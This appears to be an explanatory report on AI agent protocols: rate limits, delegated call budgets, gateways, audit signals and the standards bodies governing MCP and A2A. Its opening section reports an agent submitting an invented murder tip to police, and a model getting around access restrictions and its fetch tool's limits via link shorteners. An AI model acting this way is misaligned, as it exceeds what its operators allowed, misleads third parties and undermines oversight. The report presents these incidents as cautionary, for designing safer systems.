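An agent can misjudge its task even when no one is attacking it. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's job was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described the case and had a form for tips.

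According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and making destructive submissions, but did not ban submitting forms. The false homicide tip Claude sent was well formed, apparently unaltered and arguably within the written limits, but Anthropic did not want Claude to send it. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation.

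A list of permitted actions would have been safer than a list of forbidden ones, because any action not on the list of permitted ones is refused by default. But such a list would have been hard to write for random web pages.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes Claude working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Written limits help only if the code enforcing them checks what the agent actually reaches. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the known cases to be minimal, but it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

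### Should protocols carry audit signals?

The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". A signed request naming the company behind the agent might have shortened the delay, because the police could have contacted Anthropic in July. Such information is an audit signal, which helps people find misuse even if the protocol couldn't prevent it.

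The proposed charter for the IETF's agentproto group put the "behavioral security" of agents out of scope. In Vienna, Altanai Bisht objected to excluding it completely. She wanted a protocol to provide audit signals that would help applications detect fake calls and synthetic media, though she did not expect it to solve deepfakes. Zaheduzzaman Sarker said that passing context across trust boundaries was about traceability and accountability, which is also a reason for a protocol to carry some of these signals.

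Suresh Krishnan expected OAuth to handle what an agent is, what it may do and how parties communicate policy. It makes sense to keep such matters out of a communication protocol, partly because two groups might define the same permission differently and no group can define good behaviour for every application. A hotel might welcome an agent that compares fifty rooms, while an emergency service would want it to stop after one call. Audit signals also expose more about users, and an agent's signals about itself are unreliable if someone has misled it.

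Bisht asks for less than a general rule for agents' behaviour, and a protocol could provide much of it by carrying facts such as who signed a request, which mandate it relied on, whether a person approved it and what the receiver did. The companies need a common format for these facts because each holds only part of the record. AP2 shows that this is possible for payments, since each signed receipt contains a hash of the mandate it answers. After the Boston mix-up, the traveller, the hotel and the credential provider could at least agree on what the traveller had approved and when, although AP2 doesn't settle who should pay for the room.

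## Rate limits, budgets and runaway requests

A request can carry a valid signature, token and mandate and still do harm if thousands of others arrive at the same time. The Internet had its first "congestion collapse" in October 1986, when it had about 10,000 users, according to ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*. The data rate between two sites in Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. The computers' attempts to recover from delays had made the delays worse, without any attack on the network.

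### How senders learned to slow down

TCP sends a packet again if no acknowledgement arrives in time. Jacobson (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, explains that the timers allowed for too little variation in delay. On a network running at 75% of capacity, round-trip times can vary by a factor of sixteen, so senders sent duplicates of packets that were only waiting in a queue. The duplicates made the queues longer, which caused more timeouts and more duplicates.

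Jacobson and his colleague Mike Karels changed the software on the sending computers:

- The timer tracks how much delays vary as well as their average, and the sender waits exponentially longer after each failed attempt.
- A new connection starts with one packet in transit and doubles the number every round trip.
- When a packet goes missing, the sender halves the amount it considers safe to have in transit. While nothing goes missing, it adds about one packet per round trip.

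The sender cuts back faster than it speeds up because a network fills more easily than it empties. In a test with four transfers sharing a link, 4,000 of 11,000 packets were retransmissions under the old rules, compared with 89 of 8,281 under the new ones. Routers didn't have to change because they already dropped packets when full, and senders could use those losses as a signal. According to Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet*, later designs also respond to growing delay, so they can slow down before packets are lost.

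The remedy worked partly because few people had a reason to refuse it. Many machines got their TCP from Berkeley's Unix, so one new version could reach them all. It also made transfers faster for the people who installed it. In one test, a single transfer ran at 16 kilobytes per second instead of 7.

Jacobson recognized, however, that senders can keep the total traffic within the network's capacity but can't make sure that everyone gets a fair share, because only the routers where the traffic meets have enough information for that. A sender that ignores losses can take the capacity that other senders give up, and someone who floods a hotel's server on purpose wants to crowd out everyone else. The hotel has to discard the excess itself or get a network closer to the source to do it.

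Agents fall somewhere between these cases. Most owners don't want to overload a hotel, but an agent looking for the last cheap seat may gain by asking more often than its rivals. Companies also build agents on many harnesses, so no single update would reach them all.

### Token buckets and status 429

Services often enforce limits with a token bucket, whose tokens are only a count and are unrelated to access tokens. The bucket holds at most *B* tokens and gains *r* tokens per second. Each accepted request uses one token, and when the bucket is empty, the service rejects or delays requests. In *t* seconds, the service accepts at most *B* + *rt* requests, because it starts with at most *B* tokens and gains at most *rt* more. If *B* is 20 and *r* is 2, an airline accepts at most 140 requests in a minute.

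The airline can deduct one token for a fare search and ten for holding a seat. But an agent that holds another seat every ten minutes stays within almost any rate limit and can have forty seats by the evening. To prevent this, the airline needs a separate cap on how many seats one customer can hold at once.

A web server can tell a client to slow down by sending HTTP status 429, "Too Many Requests", with an optional `Retry-After` header specifying how long to wait. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defines the code but leaves servers to decide how to identify users and count requests. It notes that a server under attack may be better off dropping connections, because sending 429 responses also uses resources.

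A client that gets a 429 has already gone too far. Polli, Martinez and Miller (2026), in *RateLimit header fields for HTTP*, propose headers that let a server warn it earlier:

```
RateLimit-Policy: "search";q=100;w=60
RateLimit: "search";r=12;t=20
```

The first line gives a quota of 100 requests per 60 seconds. The second shows that the client can make at most 12 requests in the next 20 seconds. The server can also identify whose quota a request used, which would help a travel company's agent that works for many travellers. The draft has units for requests, bytes and simultaneous requests, but not for money or seats.

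The headers are only advisory. A server may refuse a client that has quota left, and it must still protect itself from clients that ignore them. Polli and colleagues also warn that if many clients learn the same reset time, they may all return then, so servers should vary the times slightly.

Work on the rate-limit headers has been slow. IETF's *I-D Action* (2021) announced version 02 of the draft. Pardue reviewed version 10 in *draft-ietf-httpapi-ratelimit-headers-10 early Httpdir review* and thought the design seemed sound, but marked the document "not ready". Version 11 followed in May 2026.

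### What MCP and A2A leave open

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to limit the rate of tool calls, but gives no number and no standard signal for a client that exceeds the limit. A server might report the problem as a tool error, which clients should pass to the model so that it can try again. Retrying immediately makes sense when the model has entered a date in the wrong format, but not when the server is overloaded. The harness should therefore enforce a wait before the retry in ordinary code.

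A gateway that counts MCP calls by tool may also need the number of seats each call requests. The server can mark that parameter for the client to copy into a header, so the gateway can add up the seats without reading the message body. Marked parameters can't be decimals, so the server would have to state a fare of $419.50 in cents. A simple counter would also count a booking twice if the server requested more information, because the client has to repeat the call to supply it.

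None of A2A's nine task states means that a client has sent too many requests. Over HTTP, the airline's agent could return a 429 (Too Many Requests) status, or it could reject the task and explain why in the text. Companies that want a task to carry a hop count or a budget could define an A2A extension, but like the spending limit, either could be lost without an error.

### How one request becomes thousands

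If the personal agent asks five agents for options, each of them asks five more, and this continues to a depth of four, the traveller's single request causes 780 more. Retries multiply in a similar way. If each of four layers makes up to three attempts, the bottom service can receive 81 requests when it is already failing and least able to handle them.

| Level | Five calls each | Up to three attempts each | Both |
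|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | 25 | 9 | 225 |
| 3 | 125 | 27 | 3,375 |
| 4 | 625 | 81 | 50,625 |
| Total | 780 | 120 | 54,240 |

A limit at each hop can miss both problems. If every agent may make ten calls per request it receives, all 780 requests go through, because no agent makes more than five. In the retry example, every program stays within its limit of three attempts. The airline's reservation server might flag 81 calls from the airline's agent, but that agent serves many customers, so its quota is probably generous. The token bucket above would also accept all 81 calls if they arrived evenly over a minute.

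Reliable measurements of runaway traffic between AI agents are hard to find. The closest well-documented case comes from SIP, the Internet phone protocol. A SIP server can forward one call to several places, so that a desk phone and a mobile both ring. *Addressing an Amplification Vulnerability in Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Forking Proxies* (Sparks, Lawrence and colleagues, 2008) describes two servers with two accounts each, where every account forwards calls to both accounts on the other server. The number of requests doubles at each hop, so SIP's recommended limit of 70 hops would end the forwarding only after about 2^71 requests.

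Engineers tried a version of the attack at a test event, with more servers and a hop limit of at most 20. After a handful of messages, the servers flooded each other with messages for several hours, and at that rate they would have needed almost ten days to finish. A few servers rebooted and then rejoined the flood. The engineers caused this flood deliberately, but Sparks and colleagues warn that a configuration mistake could also cause one.

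### Hop counts, loop detection and shrinking budgets

A hop count is a number in the request that each forwarding program reduces by one. The request stops when the count reaches zero. This limits how long a chain of requests can get but not how many requests each program can send, so a hop limit of four would allow all 780 requests in the example.

To detect loops, each server adds a mark to the request and checks whether its own mark is already there. This would have stopped the two-server SIP attack after 14 requests. But a request can return for a good reason, for example when a call comes back to a server with a new destination. SIP servers therefore reject a returning request only if nothing that affects its route has changed. For agents, a task identifier that ordinary code copies from message to message would be a more reliable mark than the text of the request, whose wording can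 vary.

Loop detection fails against an attacker with more accounts. If ten accounts each forward to all ten, one call produces 9,864,100 requests even when every server checks for loops. Sparks and colleagues therefore added a number called Max-Breadth, normally 60, which each server divides among the branches of a call. A server that forwards a call to two places might give each branch 30. When a branch finishes, its share can be reused, so Max-Breadth limits how many branches run at once but not the total.

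They considered never returning the shares, which would have limited the total as well. They rejected this because it would have restricted how far calls could reach and probably broken existing systems. Agent protocols have fewer old systems to protect, so the stricter version seems worth reconsidering. Suppose a task starts with a budget of *b* calls. Each call costs one unit, and the caller gives the receiving agent part of what remains. If the receiving agents get budgets *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on, the caller must keep to this rule:

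(1 + *b*₁) + (1 + *b*₂) + … ≤ *b*

No step creates new units, so the whole task makes at most *b* calls in total, including retries, however deep the delegation goes. With a budget of 100, the personal agent could call five agents and give each of them 19 units. Each of those could call five more and give them 2 units each. The task could never reach 780 calls. A budget for money or computing time can shrink in the same way.

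Callers have to guess how much each branch will need, so the hotel search might run out of calls while the flight search has plenty left. A dishonest agent could also write a larger number, or give the same 19 units to several agents. Attenuated tokens prevent an agent from raising the number but not from using it twice, because every copy of the token looks valid. To catch reuse, each service has to check a shared counter before it acts, which adds a message to every call and shows the counter's operator where the task went. Spending is easier to control, because the credential provider already sees every payment it authorises.

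### Whom to count

| Limit per | What it catches | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Address | A flood from one machine | An attacker can use many machines, and innocent agents behind one gateway share an address |
| Agent | One faulty copy | The owner can start more agents |
| Principal | All the agents working for one person or company | A principal can open several accounts, and the service has to learn who the principal is |
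| Task | Fan-out and retries across several companies | An agent can start a new task or drop the identifier |

If each agent may make *L* requests a minute, an owner with *n* agents can make *nL*. The limit does little to restrain an owner who can easily create more agents. Sparks and colleagues note that some telephone services required only an email address to open an account. An owner of AI agents may multiply requests by adding agents without intending abuse, since starting a hundred copies is an ordinary way to finish a job faster.

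The airline should instead count requests against someone who has something to lose, such as a travel company with a contract or a deposit. Once the airline has authenticated the company, it can set one quota and let the company divide it among its agents. However, newcomers, including travellers who run their own agents, would probably start with very small quotas.

Limits per principal and per task also conflict with privacy. Suppliers that know the same traveller by different identifiers can't tell that they are all serving the same runaway task.

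### Gateways as enforcement points

A company's own gateway is convenient for enforcing limits because it can keep one count for all copies of an agent, and an administrator can stop them all from one place. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects* lists two open-source gateways, agentgateway and Agent Router, and describes Agent Router as a way for companies to manage access, routing and usage. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, includes rate limiting among a gateway's functions.

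A gateway can count only the traffic that passes through it. *Multi-agent Collaboration Protocol Suite* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes gateways that register agents, help them find each other and apply trust policies. Once two agents have set up a session, they exchange messages directly, so the gateway can limit new sessions but not the messages within one. If the 780 requests in the example cross many companies, only a few of them pass through each company's gateway.

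Gateways can also make runaway traffic worse. Polli and colleagues note that an intermediary may retry a request without telling the client, which uses up the client's quota. Sparks and colleagues warn that some intermediaries remove a request's history to hide one side of a call from the other. If two of these intermediaries are in the same loop, neither can detect it. Rosenberg and Jennings describe an agent that relays a conversation as similar to this type of intermediary, so a relaying agent should keep the task identifier and hop count even when it hides other details.

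A gateway's operator can also slow a rival's agents as easily as faulty ones, and outsiders can't readily tell whether a lower quota is due to an overloaded server or a commercial decision. This matters little when a travel company runs a gateway for its own agents. But if travellers' agents can reach most airlines only through one cloud provider's gateway, that provider decides how many fares they can compare.

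### Where each limit belongs

The placement test gives these results:

| Limit | Who has complete information? | Useful partial version | Who bears the cost? | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network congestion | Nobody, though routers see the queues and senders see the losses | Senders that slow down after a loss | Every sender | Transport software, with routers enforcing fair shares |
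| Requests to one service | The service | A client or gateway that follows the service's published quota | The service, and clients that have to wait | The service |
| Depth and loops | Nobody, unless the request carries its history | A hop limit within one company | Every program that forwards the request | A field in the application layer that ordinary code copies |
| Total calls in a task | The operator of a shared counter | A divided budget that honest agents respect | Every service that checks the counter, and the principal in lost privacy | The principal's side sets the budget, and each receiver checks it |
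| Spending | The credential provider | A cap in the agent's harness | The traveller, who has to choose a limit | The credential provider |

If the travel company's agent charges for each search, the company earns more when the traveller's personal agent gets stuck in a loop. The traveller's side should therefore set the total budget for a task, even though the services have to help enforce it.

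## Who writes and controls the standards

A shared budget for a task works only if airlines and hotels agree to check it. Someone has to write that rule, decide whether it is compulsory and find out which companies follow it. The people who write the rules for MCP and A2A work under the Agentic AI Foundation. The IETF is working on related functions such as discovery and identity, and several other bodies have smaller roles.

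### The Agentic AI Foundation

The Agentic AI Foundation launched in December 2025 as part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Anthropic contributed MCP. Block, a payments company, contributed an agent program called goose, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents. By 22 October 2026 the foundation had 305 member organisations (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Recent members include Ant Group, the Gates Foundation and the Royal Bank of Canada.

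Companies pay to join at Platinum, Gold or Silver level. Associate membership is mainly for non-profits, universities and public bodies, and NIST joined as an associate member in 2026. In Linux Foundation projects, top-tier members usually get a seat on the governing board, while lower-tier members together elect a few representatives.

When MCP joined, its maintainers said that each project would keep control of its own technical direction, while the board would control the budget, recruit members and approve new projects. A board seat therefore doesn't give its holder the power to change a protocol. A technical committee oversees how the projects develop and fit together, but it doesn't write their specifications either.

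Under the rules MCP adopted in 2025, anyone can propose a change, but the proposal needs a sponsor among the maintainers. A small group of core maintainers then accepts or rejects it, and the lead maintainers can veto that decision. The first lead maintainers were the two Anthropic engineers who created MCP. A hotel chain that wanted every MCP call to carry a task budget would have to persuade the maintainers, whether or not it had paid for Gold membership. It would still have an advantage, because it could pay staff to spend months on the proposal.

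A2A gave companies more formal power. In 2025 its steering committee had one seat for each of eight technology companies: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cisco, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM.

A2A joined the foundation in August 2026 at the "Growth Stage" maturity level. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) argues that neutral governance protects the standard from the constraints of a single vendor. That seems right for Google, which can no longer change A2A alone, but neutral governance offers less protection against interests that the large vendors share. Several of the eight sell computing by the hour or by the request, so they may be slow to require a limit that makes agents send fewer requests.

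### How the IETF decides

The IETF has no members. People take part as individuals, and anyone can join a mailing list for free. Working group chairs judge whether there is "rough consensus" rather than holding a vote. Rough consensus means the group has dealt with every serious objection, though not necessarily to the objector's satisfaction. Pete Resnick explains in his 2014 guide to the practice that a hundred people in favour and five against might not be rough consensus, because the five may have found a flaw that nobody has addressed.

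A new subject usually starts with a request for a "birds of a feather" session, or BoF, where people discuss whether there is a problem the IETF should work on. If the session goes well, supporters revise a charter that sets out what the proposed working group may do. The IETF's steering group invites public comments and then decides whether to approve the charter. The working group starts on a standard only after the charter is approved, and each finished document goes through another round of public comment and approval.

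A large amount of agent work began to go through this process in 2026. Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* (2026) describes a March session in Shenzhen that surveyed the field, including work at other bodies. Three of the IETF's five BoFs in Vienna in July were about agents: agentproto, DAWN and DMSC.

New groups have formed partly because existing ones did not want the work. Responding to a draft on agents and HTTP, Nottingham (2025) said that the HTTP group would probably not take on such work, which applied to one class of application and was contentious enough to deserve a separate group, "or three".

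### The agentproto show of hands

Krishnan filed the request for agentproto on 17 May 2026, and the IETF's leaders approved it on 11 June. The session drew IETF attendance of 368, in the room and online. At the end, the chairs asked eight questions. The IETF minutes give these results:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
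| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Three-quarters of those who voted supported forming a group "with this charter", although most thought the charter's scope was wrong. Many probably wanted the group to exist and expected to fix the charter afterwards. Laurent Ciavaglia, one of the proponents, warned that "is it correct" should not be read as "is it complete". A "no" on scope could have come from someone like Brian Trammell, who wanted the group to do less, or someone like Altanai Bisht, who wanted to add audit signals.

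The last two rows are more relevant to whether anyone will use the result. Over three times as many people offered to write or review documents as to build the protocol. The chairs added the last question during the session and only 110 people answered it, so the gap may be exaggerated. Forty-two implementers would be plenty if they included the maintainers of the main protocols, MCP and A2A. Otherwise, agentproto could produce a careful standard that those maintainers ignore.

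In the session, Santosh Pallagatti asked what would motivate the developers of MCP and A2A to rebuild on an IETF protocol when both already handle sessions and context at scale. The IETF can't order them to, and the chairs acknowledged in their IETF slides that agentproto could coordinate with A2A and MCP but not direct them. The proponents' plan, in Krishnan's request, relied on people who work both in the IETF and on those protocols. There was some sign of this working, since someone from MCP had already proposed a change to the charter.

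### What became of agentproto, DAWN and DMSC

The show of hands was not binding. The chairs were to confirm the results on a new mailing list and reopen the charter for changes. In October, the DAWN charter named AGENTPROTO as a group to coordinate with, and the IETF agenda for November's AUDIT session listed it as related work. The effort was therefore still active four months after Vienna, but neither document shows that the steering group had approved AGENTPROTO's charter.

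DAWN (Discovery of Agents With Names) became a working group. The steering group took comments on DAWN's charter until 31 August, according to IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names (dawn)* (2026), and had approved it by 22 October. The approved charter, IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), limits the group to the first step of discovery, which is letting a client learn how to reach an agent, what protocol the agent uses and, in outline, what services it offers. The group must also protect the integrity of that information.

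A travel company that knew an airline's domain could use the result to find all of the airline's public agents. It couldn't search the Internet for the cheapest flight to New York this way, because the charter excludes wide search, ranking and matching agents to a user's intent. The charter also excludes managing agents' identities and most questions of trust.

At the Vienna session, Eric Rescorla complained that the group was going to solve the easy, DNS-like part and had no plan for anything difficult (IETF, 2026). The charter fits that description. But a narrow charter is a common way to get a group approved and a document finished, and two of the things it excludes, identity and authorisation, already have working groups. The exclusion of search is more worrying, because search services could favour one airline over another and DAWN will write no rules for them.

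DMSC took longer to get a session. IETF's *BOF Requests* lists two earlier requests from Aijun Wang of China Telecom that the IETF declined. In the first, from February 2025, the initials stood for "Distributed Micro Services Communication". By January 2026 the name had changed, and in *Dynamic Multi-agents Secured Collaboration(DMSC)*, Wang (2026) called for protocols for registering agents, finding them and routing between them. The IETF approved a third version for Vienna, but only as a discussion that could not itself lead to a working group.

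DMSC's supporters want agents under different administrators to collaborate through agent gateways. Wang (2026), in *DMSC (Dynamic Multi-agent Secured Collaboration)*, names experts from Huawei, Alibaba, ZTE, IBM and China Telecom among them. Network operators and equipment makers would have an obvious reason to favor a design that needs gateways. The IETF agenda for the session sensibly included the question of where a gateway is necessary and where it is only convenient, which is close to the second question of the placement test. In late August, the IETF's *Dynamic Multi-agent Secured Collaboration (dmsc)* still listed Vienna as the only meeting.

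### Individuals with employers

People take part in the IETF as individuals, but most have employers who pay for their time and who can have a commercial interest in the standards. For example, if a discovery standard requires agents to have DNS names, companies that sell domain names may gain customers.

Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* describes about half a dozen rival or overlapping proposals. Verisign, which runs the .com registry, suggested two new kinds of DNS record for agents. Identity Digital, which says it runs more than 34 million domains, proposed DNSid, which is meant to link an agent to a responsible organisation even after the agent's keys or the domain's owner change. Naveed Ihsanullah, who wrote DNSid and works for Identity Digital, asked in Vienna whether anyone was working on durable ownership, a good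 question that his employer hopes to answer with its own proposal.

CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* raises the same concern about the commercial interests behind these proposals. One of them, the Agent Name Service, joined the Linux Foundation on 10 November, according to 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (2026). GoDaddy, which sells domain names, has worked on it. Two of the main bodies now have a project that uses DNS to find agents. An airline, for example, might therefore have to publish its details in both formats until one wins.

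### W3C, the OpenID Foundation, Ecma and ITU

Flanagan found less direct duplication between W3C and the IETF than the number of groups with "AI" in their names would suggest. W3C sets standards for web pages and browsers. Much of its agent work takes place in community groups, which anyone can join and which need only five supporters to start. W3C's *public-agentprotocol@w3.org from November 2025 by subject* (2025), a mail archive, shows that the AI Agent Protocol group met that month and that someone sought one more supporter for a group on the meaning of agents' messages. Another community group is developing WebMCP, which would let a web page offer tools to an agent in the browser. Community groups can publish reports, but these are not W3C standards.

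The OpenID Foundation works on login and on sharing identity information between companies. It maintains OpenID Connect, the login system built on OAuth, and has a community group on identity for AI. Ecma's contribution so far is NLIP, the message format for natural language. ITU is a United Nations agency where governments and companies work on telecommunications standards, including those for network security and AI in networks. In Vienna, Arnaud Taddei urged agentproto to use ITU's work and not to redefine identity and meaning where others were already working on them.

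These bodies differ in who gets a say and in what users of the standard can rely on:

| Body | Who takes part | Who decides | Patents | Conformance testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI Foundation | Anyone can propose changes to a project; organisations join as members | Each project's maintainers or steering committee | A2A's licence includes patent rights from contributors | The projects publish their own tests |
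| IETF | Anyone, as an individual | Chairs judge consensus and a steering group approves | Participants must disclose relevant patents they know of, but owners can charge | No official certification |
| W3C | Anyone in community groups; members and invited experts in working groups | Groups seek consensus and members review | Royalty-free for formal standards | Public tests, and proof of working implementations before approval |
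| OpenID Foundation | Anyone who signs a contribution agreement | Working groups draft and members vote | Contributors promise not to assert patents against users | Formal certification |
| Ecma | Member organisations | Members vote | Reasonable terms, royalty-free in some groups | Varies by standard |
| ITU | Governments, companies and other members | Governments and members seek consensus | Reasonable terms, not always free | Mostly left to others |

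None of these bodies can force a company to use its standard. An airline that ignores a requirement marked "must" breaks no law and may still exchange messages with everyone else.

### NIST and the law

NIST announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage industry-led standards, support open-source protocols and fund research on agents' security and identity. The initiative built on two consultations, one about securing agents and one about identifying and authorising them. Booth's design tenets for agent identity systems followed, and NIST then joined the Agentic AI Foundation. NIST's role is mainly advisory. It has not tried to write a rival to MCP or A2A, and companies can ignore its guidance.

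NIST can have more power when a purchasing rule refers to its work. US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information must buy products tested against a NIST standard called FIPS 140, so many government suppliers have their products tested by accredited laboratories. An equivalent for agents might require proof that a server rejects tokens meant for another server.

No general law or procurement rule in the United States or the European Union appears to require an agent protocol yet. US policy directs agencies to prefer voluntary industry standards but doesn't specify MCP or A2A. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and models but doesn't prescribe a message format.

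Some laws already require results that an agent protocol would have to deliver. European payment rules normally require a customer to authenticate an online payment with two independent factors, and the approval must be tied to a specific amount and payee. These rules still apply to a hotel's payment provider when an agent makes the booking. A law that specifies a result is easier to keep up to date than one that names a protocol, and it avoids repeating the US government's order to buy OSI. But companies must still work out whether a mandate with a $400 maximum satisfies a rule written for exact amounts.

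### Speed against scrutiny

Google announced A2A in April 2025, and the protocol reached version 1.0 eleven months later. The IETF declined a September 2025 request for a session on agent discovery, and over a year passed before it had a working group on the subject, DAWN, which has yet to publish a standard. Meanwhile, MCP's maintainers have added sessions to their protocol and later removed them.

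Supporters of company-led projects can cite that reversal as an advantage. Grace Rachmany suggested in Vienna that what the proponents called fragmentation might be early experimentation, and she asked how quickly the IETF could change course if it chose the wrong framework. Stephen Farrell's preference for waiting until someone had a working example supports the same argument, as does OSI's history.

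Rapid changes to the protocols, however, create work for everyone else who uses them. MCP's removal of sessions and A2A's renaming of fields both broke existing software. A software company can update its code in an afternoon, but an airline may need months to test a change to its reservation system.

Cullen Jennings argued for doing the work at the IETF because of its rigour on security and privacy. He wanted security well beyond current practice and thought some uses of agents might not be possible with reasonable security today. Suhas Nandakumar said that without shared standards, developers face dozens of agent frameworks with their own transports, custom code to join each pair, and keys left where any program can get them. Both men have written drafts for the kind of protocol they were defending, but the problems they describe are real.

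Formal review also brings in people with no stake in the original design. In Vienna, people who had not written the proposal raised the objections about ownership, revocation and passing authorisation data. A project run by its maintainers can also invite such criticism, but it is less obliged to answer it.

Review does not guarantee a safe standard. The IETF's 2015 standard for JSON Web Tokens, the signed format that many OAuth systems use, required every full implementation to support an algorithm called "none", which means no signature. The option was meant for tokens that were protected in some other way. That year the security researcher Tim McLean showed that several software libraries would accept a forged token if the forger labelled it "none", because they used the label in the token to decide how to check it.

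The work is probably better divided by how hard a mistake would be to reverse. A project that chooses an awkward name for a task state can change it in the next version. But a flaw in how tokens pass between companies could let strangers cancel bookings for years, because every airline would have to replace its software before anyone could safely turn off the old format. Slow review is more useful for token handling than for task names, and MCP and A2A already partly follow this approach by using OAuth rather than inventing their own authorisation.

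### Optional and untested safety features

Suppose A2A adds an optional signature that proves the traveller approved a booking. Hotels that require it will turn away travel companies that haven't adopted it, and lose sales to hotels that don't require it. Because most hotels accept unsigned requests, travel companies put off adopting the signature. Neither hotels nor travel companies gain by going first, although they might all prefer that every request be signed.

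An attacker also benefits if the hotel accepts both signed and unsigned requests, because a fraudster can send an unsigned request instead of forging a signature. Signing then protects only the honest customers who use it, and only from changes to their own messages. It doesn't protect the hotel until the hotel refuses unsigned requests.

Large companies can sometimes break the deadlock. The IETF did not require encryption in HTTP/2, but the main browsers supported the new version only over encrypted connections, so websites that wanted its speed had to encrypt. Google and Yahoo did something similar for email. For agents, a big cloud platform or travel marketplace could refuse unsigned requests. This can work quickly, but it lets one company make a safety decision that it may also use against competitors.

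Contracts can also push businesses to adopt a standard. In 2015 the card networks in the United States made shops that couldn't read chips liable for counterfeit card fraud if the customer's bank had issued a chip card. No law required shops to buy new terminals, but those that delayed now paid for fraud they could have prevented. If card networks made hotels liable for disputed agent bookings that lacked a signed mandate, many hotels would start to ask for one.

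A compulsory feature can also fail if nobody checks that programs implement it correctly. Programs that use TLS are supposed to verify that a server's certificate is valid and belongs to the right domain. In 2012 researchers from Stanford and the University of Texas found that many programs outside web browsers, including some used for payments, did this wrongly or not at all. The programs still worked in normal use, because a missing check makes no difference until someone presents a false certificate.

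Tests of whether two programs can work together tend to miss this kind of fault, because they send valid requests and see whether they succeed. A safety test has to send bad ones and see whether the server refuses. For the hotel's booking server, the tests might include:

- a token addressed to the airline
- a mandate that expired an hour ago
- a $620 suite on a mandate for $400
- a mandate with a limit that the server doesn't recognise
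- an MCP request whose header names one tool and whose body names another.

The correct response to every one is an error. Ordinary code makes all these checks, so the tests give a clear pass or fail, and a company can run them again after each update. They would not show whether the hotel's language model can resist prompt injection, because testing that takes repeated trials and gives a rate rather than a pass or fail.

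MCP and A2A both have public test suites, and the MCP project grades its official software kits partly on the results. These tests help with faults in the kits, but an airline can still install a kit that passes and then turn off the token check because it interferes with an old system.

The OpenID Foundation's certification comes closer to what a hotel or traveller would need. A company runs the foundation's tests on its own login service, and the foundation publishes the results under the company's name. Brazil requires institutions to pass the foundation's security tests before they can join its open finance system, in which customers let one bank or app see their accounts at another. Brazil's central bank has the power to exclude any institution that fails. Agent protocols have the beginnings of such tests, but nobody yet has the power to exclude those who fail them.
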